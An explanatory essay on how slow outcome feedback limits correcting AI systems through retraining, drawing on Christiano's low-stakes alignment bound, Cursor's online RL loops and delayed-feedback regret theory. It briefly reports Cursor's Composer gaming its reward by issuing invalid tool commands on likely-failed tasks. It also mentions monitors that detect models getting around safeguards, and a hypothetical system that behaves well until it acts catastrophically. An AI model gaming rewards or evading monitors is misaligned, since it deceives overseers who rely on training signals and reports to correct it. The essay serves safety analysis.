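# Slow feedback as a limit on correcting AI systems through retraining

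## How retraining corrects an AI system, and what low stakes means

Online correction means repeatedly collecting data on what a deployed AI system does and retraining it on that data. Developers rely on it because they cannot foresee every situation a system will meet. It works best when mistakes are discovered quickly. If a coding assistant writes a faulty function, a test fails within seconds, and developers can use the failure in the next round of training. But when an AI adviser wrongly recommends that a company drop a product line, the loss may appear only in next year's accounts. By then the adviser has made many more recommendations, perhaps with the same flaw.

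One argument in AI safety is that retraining can keep a system behaving as intended if any small group of its decisions matters little. This assumes that developers can score each decision soon after the system makes it, which they may not be able to do when outcomes take a long time to appear.

### The correction loop

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training algorithms automatically adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples. Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months, then refine it in a shorter stage called post-training. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat interface or web access.

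Training needs a training signal, which is a score or label used to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a reward, a number assigned to what the model did. People may supply the reward by judging outputs, or a computer may supply it by checking a mathematical answer or running code. Retraining adjusts an existing model in the same way using new data, usually without repeating pre-training.

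Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses reinforcement learning to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted. With a more elaborate version of this reward, Cursor produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

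The loop has five steps: act, observe, diagnose, retrain and redeploy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the loop Cursor runs for its coding model, Composer. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond to its suggested edits, usually within an hour. Cursor turns those responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it. The whole loop takes about five hours.

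Automation handles diagnosis less well than the other steps. Cursor's engineers at first discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. More retraining on the same signal would have strengthened this behavior. The engineers had to find the fault in the reward and count invalid commands as failures.

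Few developers run a loop this fast. When Cursor described Tab in 2025, with a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, it noted that most other providers gave users a new model only every few months. Cursor's speed depends on users who react almost immediately. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer background tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. That would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

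### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, set out conditions under which such a loop would be enough. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. The definition also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans.

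Christiano told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he liked this way of dividing up the alignment problem because low stakes is an assumption about the world the system operates in. Assuming instead that a model will adopt whatever objective it is trained on may hide most of the difficulty. Christiano also described a system outside the low-stakes setting, whose average record would look excellent because it behaves well except for once in a quadrillion decisions, when it sets about killing everyone.

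The formal version treats deployment as a sequence of T decisions.

- x[t] is the input that the system receives at step t, and y[t] is the output it produces.
- U[t](y) is the expected utility, or overall value, if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. An aligned system is one that tries to do what people want of it. Assuming good behaviour afterwards isolates what this one decision is worth.
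- ρ (rho) is an upper limit on U[t](y) − U[t](y′) for any two outputs y and y′. It is the most that a single decision can change.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. Developers can train on all the data up to step t in time for the decision at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O(·) means "at most some constant multiple of". The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. Christiano noted that the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

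Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted shortfall per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose one decision can cost at most $10, the system makes 100 decisions before retraining takes effect, and the constant is one. The bound then allows a total shortfall of $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 each, and $10 million over 100 million decisions, or ten cents each. Over the first 10,000 decisions it allows $10 each, which guarantees nothing because no decision can cost more than that. On these assumptions, the bound is informative only once T exceeds k², so a longer latency both weakens the guarantee and delays it.

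*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the operators reset the data centre. The isolation and resets are meant to keep the stakes low. The developers retrain the agent every k steps throughout deployment. Buhl and colleagues accept that this part of their case does not hold in a high-stakes setting, where even a few errors can cause great harm.

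### Why low stakes and a good objective would suffice

Christiano argued that if developers had a perfect objective, so that they could compute U[t](y) exactly, they could reach the low-stakes goal by ordinary reinforcement learning during deployment. He worked through the case k = 1 and expected longer latencies to behave similarly.

Write y*[t] for the output that an aligned model would give at step t. U[t] already assumes aligned behaviour after step t. Making the actual decision y[t] and behaving well from then on is therefore worth the same as arriving at step t + 1 and behaving well there:

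U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y*[t+1])

Summing the differences U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all the steps cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the value of having acted well from the start minus the value of what the system actually did. The long-run shortfall is therefore a sum of one-step gaps, none larger than ρ, and training can shrink each gap directly by rewarding outputs with a higher U[t].

The same reasoning applies to distributional shift, in which a trained system goes wrong because its inputs have come to differ from those it was trained on. A system that answers tax questions, for example, may give bad answers after the law changes. In a low-stakes setting, the developers do not have to anticipate the change. The system does badly for a while, the new cases enter the training data, and retraining restores its performance. Because each bad answer does little harm, the whole period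 of adjustment does little harm too.

The remaining problem is finding a good objective, which low stakes do not make easy. Retraining on a poorly chosen score only makes a system better at earning that score. Christiano imagined a society with so many safeguards that any large change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that society through a series of small changes if people could not tell what the changes were doing.

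### What learning theory supplies

The √T comes from online learning, the theory of learners that must make each decision before they see the resulting loss. The standard measure of failure is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) analyses online gradient descent, which adjusts the learner after every decision by a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. The book proves that this method's regret is at most (3/2)GD√T, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed choices and G limits how steeply the loss can change. Average regret therefore falls towards zero as T grows. The book also proves that no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √T, even when the losses come from a fixed random source.

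Both the algorithm and the proof depend on convexity. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so the slope at any point limits how much better the best choice could be. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. Christiano admitted that his proof therefore does not apply to neural networks, and that theorists can usually show little of interest about gradient descent on them.

He expected something similar to hold anyway. He reasoned that when gradient descent fails to find the best model, the failure limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so the sensible benchmark is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and the regret argument requires little more than that. He called the argument heuristic and said he would revise his view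 if experiments went against it. The new benchmark is less useful to a company that could have hired a competent human adviser, because the best model that training can find may still be worse than that adviser.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) closes part of the gap for networks so wide that training can fit the data while keeping the weights very near their random starting values. In that small region the loss is almost convex, so algorithms for convex problems still work, with a small added error at each step. The learner then has low regret against the best network in the region. But the width that the theorem requires grows with at least the 36th power of the number of data points the network must be able to fit. Fitting ten points would require a width of at least 10³⁶, ignoring constants, which is far beyond any working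 network. For the models that companies deploy, the √T bound is still a reasonable expectation but hasn't been proven.

### When nobody yet knows which decision was best

The assumption that developers can compute U[t](y) is a problem when a decision's consequences take time to appear, and better theorems about neural networks would not solve it. Christiano's k covers the time needed to retrain and redeploy, starting from data that already contain the value of each decision. This is nearly true of the data for Cursor's Tab, since the user either accepts the suggestion or does not. It is false for the business adviser, because its recommendations show up in the accounts only after an outcome delay, the time between an action and the moment when its consequences become observable. The wait that matters in practice is the correction latency, which is the outcome delay plus the time needed to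 diagnose the error, retrain the system and redeploy it. Cutting retraining from five hours to one would barely shorten that wait for a system whose results take a year.

Christiano addressed this problem briefly. He wrote that developers cannot hope to compute the real utility differences, because the best decision may depend on hard empirical facts about which they will get no feedback for years. He therefore lowered the goal from doing as well as an aligned model however events turn out to doing as well in subjective expectation, as judged by someone who does not know the outcome. He did not think this changed the basic picture.

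For the details he pointed to his earlier essay *Towards formalizing universality*, where he tries to define what it means for one reasoner to be better informed than another. His definition starts with an observer who has certain beliefs, and depends on whose estimates that observer would trust after seeing both sets. It doesn't require the better-informed reasoner to be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact will make some estimates worse. He acknowledges that expecting a system to behave well is weaker than knowing that it will. The answer also depends on the observer. Google's engineers might believe that their AI serves a user's interests while the user, starting from different beliefs, disagrees.

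For slow decisions, this fallback changes what retraining can fix, because the score now depends on the foresight of an evaluator, the person or model that judges the action. If the evaluator wrongly expects that dropping product lines will pay off, retraining every five hours will make the adviser recommend it more consistently, and a regret bound measured in the evaluator's expectations can hold the whole time. The research agent that Buhl and colleagues describe faces the same risk. Its training signal comes from a debate in which AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, and a simulated human judge decides before anyone has tried to build on the research.

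Christiano explained the choice of when to judge an AI's work to Filan with the example of an email that an AI writes on someone's behalf. The sender can judge the email on reading it, after the friend replies, or three years later by the state of the friendship. Later judgements require less foresight, though he worried that longer horizons also leave more room for manipulating the measures. Later judgements also delay correction, since the system would keep writing emails for three years before the developer could train on the score. Scoring the email today avoids that delay, but the developer is then training on a guess about the friendship.

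## How slow outcomes raise the stakes of small decisions

A system that sends 50 emails a day will send almost 55,000 in the three years it takes to see how the first one affected a friendship. If every email contains the same slight misjudgement, none of them matters much alone, but together they may do real damage before the developer learns about the first. The amount of damage depends on the correction latency, the time between an error and its correction, and retraining usually takes up little of that time.

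### Where the time goes

Most of the wait usually comes from waiting for outcomes to appear and diagnosing what went wrong. Cursor's five-hour loop is unusually fast, but even releasing a new model only every few months is quick compared with the time outcomes take to appear in policy, research and business.

Interest rate policy is a well-studied case of slow feedback. Central banks raise rates to hold prices down. Havranek and Rusnak (2013) reviewed 67 published studies and found that prices reach their lowest point an average of 29 months after a rate rise. In developed economies, the delay is between 25 and 50 months. A committee that meets eight times a year would make about 19 more decisions in 29 months, before it saw the full effect of the first. If it took advice from an AI system that was retrained every month, the developer would retrain the system 29 times in that period. Part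 of the effect appears earlier, so the committee would learn something before then.

It takes longer to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, and the delay is harder to measure. People who study medical research often cite a figure of 17 years between research and clinical practice. *How long does biomedical research take?* traces the number to three estimates that agree on 17 years but cover different, partly overlapping stages. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on these delays and found few that were comparable. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites work by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, which found that only a quarter of prominent basic-science papers with clear medical potential had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. When a discovery did reach medicine, the first highly cited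 human study came a median of 24 years after the discovery.

These figures overstate the wait for some kinds of error. A scientist can learn within weeks that an experiment has failed. It takes far longer to learn that a whole line of work was a worse choice than the alternatives, and if the work never leads to a trial, there may be no single event that shows it was a mistake.

In business, diagnosis can take as long as the outcome itself. When one company buys another for more than the value of the target's identifiable assets, it records the excess as goodwill, which it must write down if the purchase proves to be worth less. Kevin Li and Richard Sloan found that these write-downs come at least two years after operating performance and share prices start to deteriorate, according to their abstract in Alpha Architect's *Have Goodwill Accounting Gone Bad?* (2011). Hayn and Hughes (2006),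 in *Leading Indicators of Goodwill Impairment*, found that investors can't adequately predict write-downs from the information companies publish.

eBay's purchase of the internet phone company Skype shows the sequence. According to *Investor Sentiments, Ill-Advised Acquisitions and Goodwill Impairment*, eBay paid $2.6 billion in September 2005, its share price fell steeply in 2006, and the company announced the bad news on 1 October 2007. Managers may know about a failed purchase well before they admit it in the accounts. A developer that trained an AI adviser on published accounts would still have to wait for the admission.

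Stopping a model is much faster. OpenAI has built a system that can stop any model running on its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Detection can also be quick for some kinds of misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes automated monitors that check whether a model is stealing data, causing damage, entering systems without permission or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of a concern appearing.

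Those monitors work because misconduct such as stealing data is already wrong when it happens and is visible in the record of what the model did. A recommendation to drop a product line may be well argued and within the adviser's authority, yet turn out to be a mistake only because of how customers behave the next year. Until then, nobody has a reason to stop the model.

### The cost of decisions in flight

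Suppose an AI system makes 2,000 business recommendations a day, and a systematic flaw makes each one cost the client $500 compared with sound advice. The total loss before correction is the daily number of decisions, times the correction latency in days, times the cost of each decision:

- With a latency of 14 days, the system makes 28,000 flawed recommendations, which cost $14 million.
- With a latency of 300 days, it makes 600,000, which cost $300 million.

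Each recommendation is no worse in the second case. In Christiano's low-stakes bound, ρ is still $500, but k has risen from 28,000 to 600,000.

If the 300 days consist of a 270-day outcome delay and 30 days for diagnosis, retraining and redeployment, then 540,000 decisions are in flight when the first bad result arrives on day 270, meaning they have been made but nobody yet knows their outcomes. If the operators recognised the flaw at once and stopped the system within 35 seconds, they would avoid the last 60,000 recommendations and save $30 million. The other $270 million would already be committed. If the flaw had been visible in the logs and had triggered an alert after 30 minutes, the system would have made about 42 flawed recommendations, at a cost of $21,000.

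Losses also keep appearing after the repair. If the operators let the system run until day 300, clients would see the results of its last flawed recommendations on day 570. For nine months, the corrected system would run while bad results it did not cause kept arriving.

The example assumes that every recommendation has the flaw. If only one in a hundred does, the loss over 300 days falls to $3 million, but the flaw is harder to spot among ordinary results, so diagnosis may take longer. The loss is measured against sound advice, so a client who loses $500 on each recommendation could still do better than with no adviser.

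In 2021 Zillow, an American property website, was buying homes to resell, which meant forecasting what each would sell for some months later. It made many of these purchases before it could learn whether its earlier forecasts were right. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million, roughly $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for the homes than it now expected to sell them for.

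Zillow closed the programme, and its chief executive said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company anticipated. It still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. RISMedia (2021) reported that Zillow held about 9,800 homes at the time, with 8,200 under contract. Its earlier commitments required it to keep buying even after it had recognised the error and decided to stop. Zillow's individual decisions were much larger than $500, and the case involved faulty forecasts in an unusual housing market and no retraining. The delay was also only months long.

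### Why the damage can grow faster than the delay

The $500 example adds up the costs of the decisions as if they were separate. Several features of AI deployment can make the total higher.

Copies of one model share its errors. Imagine 600,000 decisions whose typical error is $500, with each error as likely to help the client as to hurt. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total typically comes to $500 × √600,000, or about $387,000. If every error goes the same way, the total is $300 million. Between these extremes, for n decisions with a typical error σ and a correlation r between any two errors, the typical total is

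σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

With r at 0.01, this gives about $30 million. A correlation too weak to notice in any pair of decisions makes the total nearly 80 times larger. Human advisers also share errors, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, but no two are exact copies.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that AI can collect knowledge from an organisation's manuals, databases and staff practices and make it available everywhere. A hidden assumption in that knowledge can then spread through the organisation before anyone recognises it.

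Later decisions also build on earlier ones. Once a company has dropped a product line, its adviser may sensibly recommend ending the supplier contracts, closing the warehouse and moving the engineers to other work. If the cost of each new mistake rose in proportion to the number already made, the total would grow with the square of the latency. Going from 14 days to 300 would then multiply the loss by about 460, compared with 21 in the original example. Real decisions need not follow this rule, and some later decisions will happen to limit the damage.

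Retraining changes what the model does next but doesn't undo the effects of its past decisions. Zillow could at least resell its houses at a loss, but a company that realises after a year that it should have kept a product may find that its engineers have left and its customers have signed with a competitor. Even a perfectly corrected model might then recommend staying out of the market, because the option that was right a year ago is no longer available.

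### Results that arrive after the model has gone

AI developers replace their models so often that many results will arrive after the model they concern has stopped running. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. After that, other companies' software can no longer use the model through Anthropic's programming interface. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only about two weeks for previews.

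The table below combines those records with the shutdown dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the release dates in OpenAI's *Changelog*. The starting dates for GPT-5 and the Claude models come from their technical names. The last column assumes that customers use a model equally on every day of its life and that results take 270 days.

| Model | Start | Shutdown | Days | Share of results that arrive before shutdown |
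|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 chat model | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 160 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 14 January 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 190 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 | 45% |

If outcomes took two years to appear, the last column would be zero for every model. The percentages would be somewhat higher if customers used each model most heavily when it was new.

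A model can also change without changing its name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" gives developers whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released or updated it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, about once a month. At that pace, the model that gave a piece of advice would be eight or nine versions out of date by the time a 270-day result arrived. A client that had recorded only the name would not know which version gave the advice.

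Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term, so its staff could in principle run a retired model again to investigate a bad result. But the company acknowledges that outside researchers lose access to retired models for continuing and comparative studies. A client who wanted to know why Opus 4.1 gave a certain recommendation in 2025 could no longer ask it the same question again.

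### Human institutions also wait years for results

Central banks, medical researchers and company boards already make decisions despite these delays, and few people think they should stop. A human consultant with the $500 flaw would also repeat the same mistake for 300 days. The delay alone therefore gives no new reason to worry if an AI adviser takes over some of their decisions at the old pace, with the same reviews and alongside independent advisers.

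But a consultancy that makes 20 recommendations a day would make 6,000 in that time and lose $3 million. The AI system loses a hundred times as much because it makes a hundred times as many recommendations. Human institutions have learned to tolerate this delay, but they did so while making decisions at the much lower volumes that people can manage.

An institution's safeguards may not keep up as its AI system makes more decisions. A Stanford Law School essay proposes measuring this with "accountability elasticity", which is how far an institution's ability to explain, interrupt, contest and correct decisions grows as its AI system does more. If use of the system rose a hundredfold, for example, someone would have to review the additional decisions. The essay mentions the American health insurer Cigna, where a doctor formally stood behind every denied claim, but physicians reportedly denied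 claims in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One reported case does not establish that review always fails to keep up, and an organisation could hire more reviewers. However, when outcomes are slow, those reviewers would still have to judge decisions before the results came in.

Institutions can sometimes shorten the wait. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considers how the usual 17 years between research and practice might fall to 17 months or less for a COVID-19 vaccine. The pressure to move faster came from a crisis that was killing people and had shut down much of ordinary life. A flaw that costs $500 at a time does not create that kind of pressure. In ordinary times, institutions often do not know how slow their feedback is. Morris and colleagues concluded that poor knowledge of research delays effectively "blindfolds" the people who decide what to fund.

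### What a flaw in one model can teach its successors

A result that arrives after a model has been retired can still be useful. Developers can add a record of the situation, the recommendation and the outcome to the training data of any later model. They can also turn a known failure into a test and run it on every new model they build.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes failures that the company found in 2026 during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Its existing tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that one model's failures can improve the next, but people noticed these failures during use. If the failures had taken two years to appear,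 OpenAI would have had nothing to build the new tests from while the model was running.

How useful a late result is for retraining depends on how similar the new model is to the old one. If the new model has the same flaw, perhaps because the developer trained both with the same mistaken evaluator, the result applies to it too, and retraining on it will help. But losses will have been accumulating under both models. If the new model does not have the flaw, the losses stopped when the developer retired the old model, before anyone had diagnosed the flaw. The new model may have flaws of its own, and the first results that could reveal them are another 270 days away. In both cases, retraining does not reduce the number of flawed decisions made before the first result.

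Learning from past models best makes up for slow feedback when a flaw persists across generations, its cause is clear, and the losses so far are bearable. It helps less when models or markets change faster than results arrive. The results of a 2025 recommendation about software prices may be of little use in training a 2027 model if the industry has changed in between.

It also depends on somebody eventually recognising the flaw. In Christiano's imagined society, AI systems do their damage through thousands of tiny changes that people do not understand, and nobody recognises the flaw. The outcomes arrive but are never fully diagnosed, so the correction latency has no upper limit. In the business example, each further day without a diagnosis costs $1 million.

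High volume helps with diagnosis by producing plenty of data, but diagnosis also requires comparable results from decisions made without the AI's advice. Suppose the results of the clients' decisions normally vary by about $20,000. An 80% chance of detecting a $500 difference at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 25,000 results with the advice and 25,000 without it. Once results begin to arrive, the system supplies the first group in under two weeks. The second group shrinks as competitors adopt the same adviser, which makes it difficult to trace a loss to its cause. If every company in an industry is losing $500 per decision, the losses may look like a weak market.

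## What the mathematics of delayed feedback guarantees

Even if a developer could diagnose every late result as soon as it arrived, its system would still have to make decisions while waiting for the next one. Learning theorists have worked out how much this delay worsens performance, usually by studying a learner that repeatedly chooses among the same few options. The effect is modest if conditions stay the same and much larger if they keep changing.

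### The bandit problem

In the bandit problem, a learner chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. Every action has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. An adviser that picks one of ten sales strategies each day faces this problem, because nobody finds out how the other nine would have done. In the full-information version, the learner sees the losses of all K actions. An adviser that puts each day's deposits into one of ten funds faces this version, because anyone can look up how all ten performed.

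Regret here compares the learner with the best single action over all T rounds. Leaving out constant factors, the lowest regret any method can guarantee without delay is √(T ln K) with full information and √(KT) in the bandit problem. The bandit learner does worse because it can only learn about an action by trying it.

The guarantees also depend on how the losses are generated. In the stochastic setting, each action's losses are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, so the action that was best on average last year is still best this year. In the adversarial setting, theorists assume nothing about the pattern of losses, so a guarantee must hold even if an opponent who knew the learner's method had chosen all the losses in advance. This setting also covers changes that no opponent causes, such as an unforeseen shift in a market. Most real decisions fall somewhere between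 the two settings.

With a delay of d, the learner receives the result of round t only at the end of round t + d. After the first d rounds, it makes every decision without the results of its previous d decisions.

### Learners that take turns

The simplest way to handle a fixed delay of d rounds is to run d + 1 copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. With one decision a day and a two-day delay, one copy decides on Monday, a second on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday. Monday's result arrives on Wednesday evening, in time for the first copy to decide again on Thursday. Each copy therefore receives the result of its last decision before making another.

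Each copy makes T/(d + 1) decisions, so in the bandit problem its regret is at most about √(KT/(d + 1)). Adding up the copies gives

(d + 1) × √(KT/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)KT)

The whole group's regret is at most this sum, because each copy's regret is measured against the best action for its own rounds. Choosing the best action separately for each copy does at least as well as using one action throughout.

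With full information, the same argument gives √((d + 1)T ln K). Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich proved in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002) that no method has a lower worst-case regret than rotation. Joulani, György and Szepesvári explain in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that an opponent can keep the losses the same within each block of d + 1 rounds and change them between blocks. The learner sees the first loss from a block only after the block is over, so it in effect makes only T/(d + 1) decisions, with the loss from each multiplied by d + 1.

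Joulani and colleagues also extended rotation to delays that vary. Their method adds a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for results, so it needs one more copy than the largest number of decisions ever awaiting results at once. If one result takes ten years and all the others arrive immediately, two copies are enough. A few very slow results therefore add little to the regret, which becomes large when many decisions are awaiting results at the same time.

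Rotation wastes information, because each copy ignores what the others have learned. This does not matter in the worst case with full information, but it does in the bandit problem, where a single learner can find out more from each block by trying different actions while the losses stay the same. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) showed that the best achievable regret is √((K + d)T), up to logarithmic factors, so the delay is added to the number of actions instead of multiplying it.

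Their learner gives each action a probability and lowers it when the action does badly. They keep the adjustments small enough that no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d in one round, or 2.72 over d rounds. The learner's choices therefore stay close to those it would make if it had all the missing results.

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, turn this idea into a general method for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. They split regret into the ordinary regret of learning, which does not depend on the delay, and a part that depends on how far the learner's choices drift while results are missing. A developer can then take an algorithm designed for immediate feedback and a penalty for changing predictions, and use it even when nobody knows the delays in advance. The regret is of order √T + √D, where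 D is the sum of all the delays. If every result takes d rounds, D is about dT, so the delay again adds about √(dT) to the regret. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) finds the same √D term when the learner chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as prices, and similar actions have similar results.

### Stable and changing conditions

In the stochastic setting, Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to the ordinary regret but does not multiply it. Their method runs an ordinary learner and keeps a queue of unused results for each action. When the learner selects action 3, the method gives it a result from that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the method keeps choosing action 3 in the real world until a result comes in. Because the distribution of losses never changes, a result from a year ago is as informative as one from yesterday. The only extra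 regret comes from the repeated choices made while waiting.

Suppose that one of ten actions is best and each of the other nine loses 0.1 more per day on average. Each result takes a year to arrive. For the first year the learner has no results to learn from, and if it chooses at random, it loses an average of 0.09 a day more than the best action would, or about 33 in total. After that, results arrive every day. Apart from constant factors, the delay adds 33 to the total loss whether the deployment lasts ten years or a hundred.

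This is the largest number of missing results multiplied by the average gap between an action and the best one. The same calculation gave the $270 million that the flawed business adviser had committed by the time its first bad result arrived, with 540,000 decisions still awaiting results at $500 each.

When conditions change, old results can mislead. By the time a learner works out which fund did best last year, a different fund may be doing best. The learner can lose another d rounds this way after every change, so the total loss from the delay keeps growing with T, roughly as √(dT).

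A developer will rarely know in advance whether its system faces stochastic or adversarial losses. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) showed that one algorithm can handle both. The algorithm starts by assuming that conditions are stable and gradually rules out actions that do badly. It still tries those actions occasionally, in case they have improved, and switches permanently to an adversarial method if the results no longer fit that assumption. Its regret is of order √(KT) + √D if the losses are adversarial. If they are stochastic, the delay adds only a one-off amount of regret, like the 33 above. Up to logarithmic factors, both results match the known lower bounds, so better algorithms could not reduce the worst-case regret from delay by much.

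These adversarial guarantees compare the learner with a single fixed action, which is a modest standard when conditions change. An adviser can match the best fund of the decade and still do much worse than someone who switched funds at the right times. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) uses a benchmark that can switch actions. It handles delay by penalizing the learner for changing its choices, and because the penalty is proportional to the number of missing results, the learner adapts more slowly when more results are missing.

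### Ten years of daily decisions

If the adviser that puts each day's deposits into one of ten funds runs for ten years, then K = 10 and T = 3,650. Ignoring constants, the full-information bound without delay is √(3,650 × ln 10), or about 92. If each day's result takes 365 days to appear, the bound rises to √(366 × 3,650 × ln 10), or about 1,750. A learner cannot lose more than 1 a day, so its total loss cannot exceed 3,650.

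| Delay | Bound on regret over ten years | Average per day | Time until the average falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0.025 | 230 days |
| 30 days | 510 | 0.14 | 20 years |
| 365 days | 1,750 | 0.48 | 231 years |

These figures are for the worst possible sequence of losses, and a real adviser would usually do better. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2024) uses a standard analysis of the learner without delay that would multiply each bound by √2. Whatever the constants, a year's delay makes the regret about 19 times larger, and the learner needs 366 times as long to reach the same average regret.

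This adviser would gain little from seeing the results of the funds it did not choose. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (van der Hoeven, Zierahn and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of delay from the effect of seeing only the chosen action's loss, as in the bandit problem. It gives a lower bound for that problem of order √(KT) + √(dT ln K), which another algorithm matches. In this example the bound is about 1,940, only 11% more than with full information. Without delay, seeing only the chosen action's loss would roughly double the regret, from 92 to 191. Rotation guarantees nothing in the bandit version, because its bound of 3,655 is slightly more than the most the adviser could lose.

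Dividing the full-information bound by T gives the average regret:

√((d + 1) ln K / T)

The average depends almost entirely on the ratio of the delay to the length of the deployment. If the adviser made 100 decisions a day, T would rise to 365,000, but 36,500 decisions would be awaiting feedback at once. The average would still be 0.48, and the total would rise to about 175,000. Making decisions faster produces more data, but in the worst case all the extra decisions made during one delay face the same conditions and repeat the same mistake.

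In a stable world, making more decisions per day helps the learner tell good actions from bad ones sooner once results begin to arrive, but it does not shorten the wait for the first result. An adviser that runs for two years with a one-year delay makes half its decisions before any feedback arrives, however many it makes per day.

If the deployment is shorter than the delay, the learner gets no feedback. Bar-On and Mansour point out that regret can then grow in proportion to T, so average regret never improves. Even a somewhat longer deployment may have no useful guarantee. With ten actions and a one-year delay, the full-information bound exceeds the maximum possible loss until day 843.

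By this measure, a model that its developer retires after 190 days learns nothing from results that take 270 days. If the developer passes late results on to each new model, the successive models can count as one learner, and T covers the whole series. The theorems apply to such a series only if every model chooses from the same set of actions. That is a reasonable assumption for a choice among ten funds, but not for most business advice.

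### Why the delay need not multiply regret

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano's goal was a shortfall of order ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the latency in decisions. A delay of d rounds corresponds to k = d + 1. Scaling the full-information bound to losses of up to ρ gives ρ√(kT ln K), which grows with √k rather than k.

This makes a large difference when outcomes are slow. In the fund example, ρ is 1 and k is 366, so Christiano's formula bounds the shortfall at about 22,000, six times the most the adviser could lose. This bound becomes informative only when T exceeds k², which takes about 367 years, compared with 843 days for the full-information bound.

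The difference can come from how strongly the learner reacts to each result. Bar-On and Mansour analyse a learner that lowers an action's weight exponentially as its losses add up, with a learning rate η (eta) that sets the size of each adjustment. For a fixed delay, their bound on regret is

ln K/η + ηT(½ + 2d)

Without delay, the best η is about √(ln K/T). A learner that keeps this value when results come late incurs extra regret of about 2d√(T ln K), which is proportional to the delay d, as in Christiano's formula. If it reduces η by a factor of about √d, the regret falls to the order of √(dT ln K). A developer that retrains on year-old results should therefore change the model less in response to each result than it would if the results were fresh. Otherwise, the system may go too far while results are still pending and keep moving in the same direction long afterwards.

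Christiano worked through only the case k = 1, so his factor of k may be a cautious estimate. Replacing it with √k would strengthen his argument, because average regret would become small once the deployment was long compared with k, rather than with k². Both versions still require a deployment much longer than the delay.

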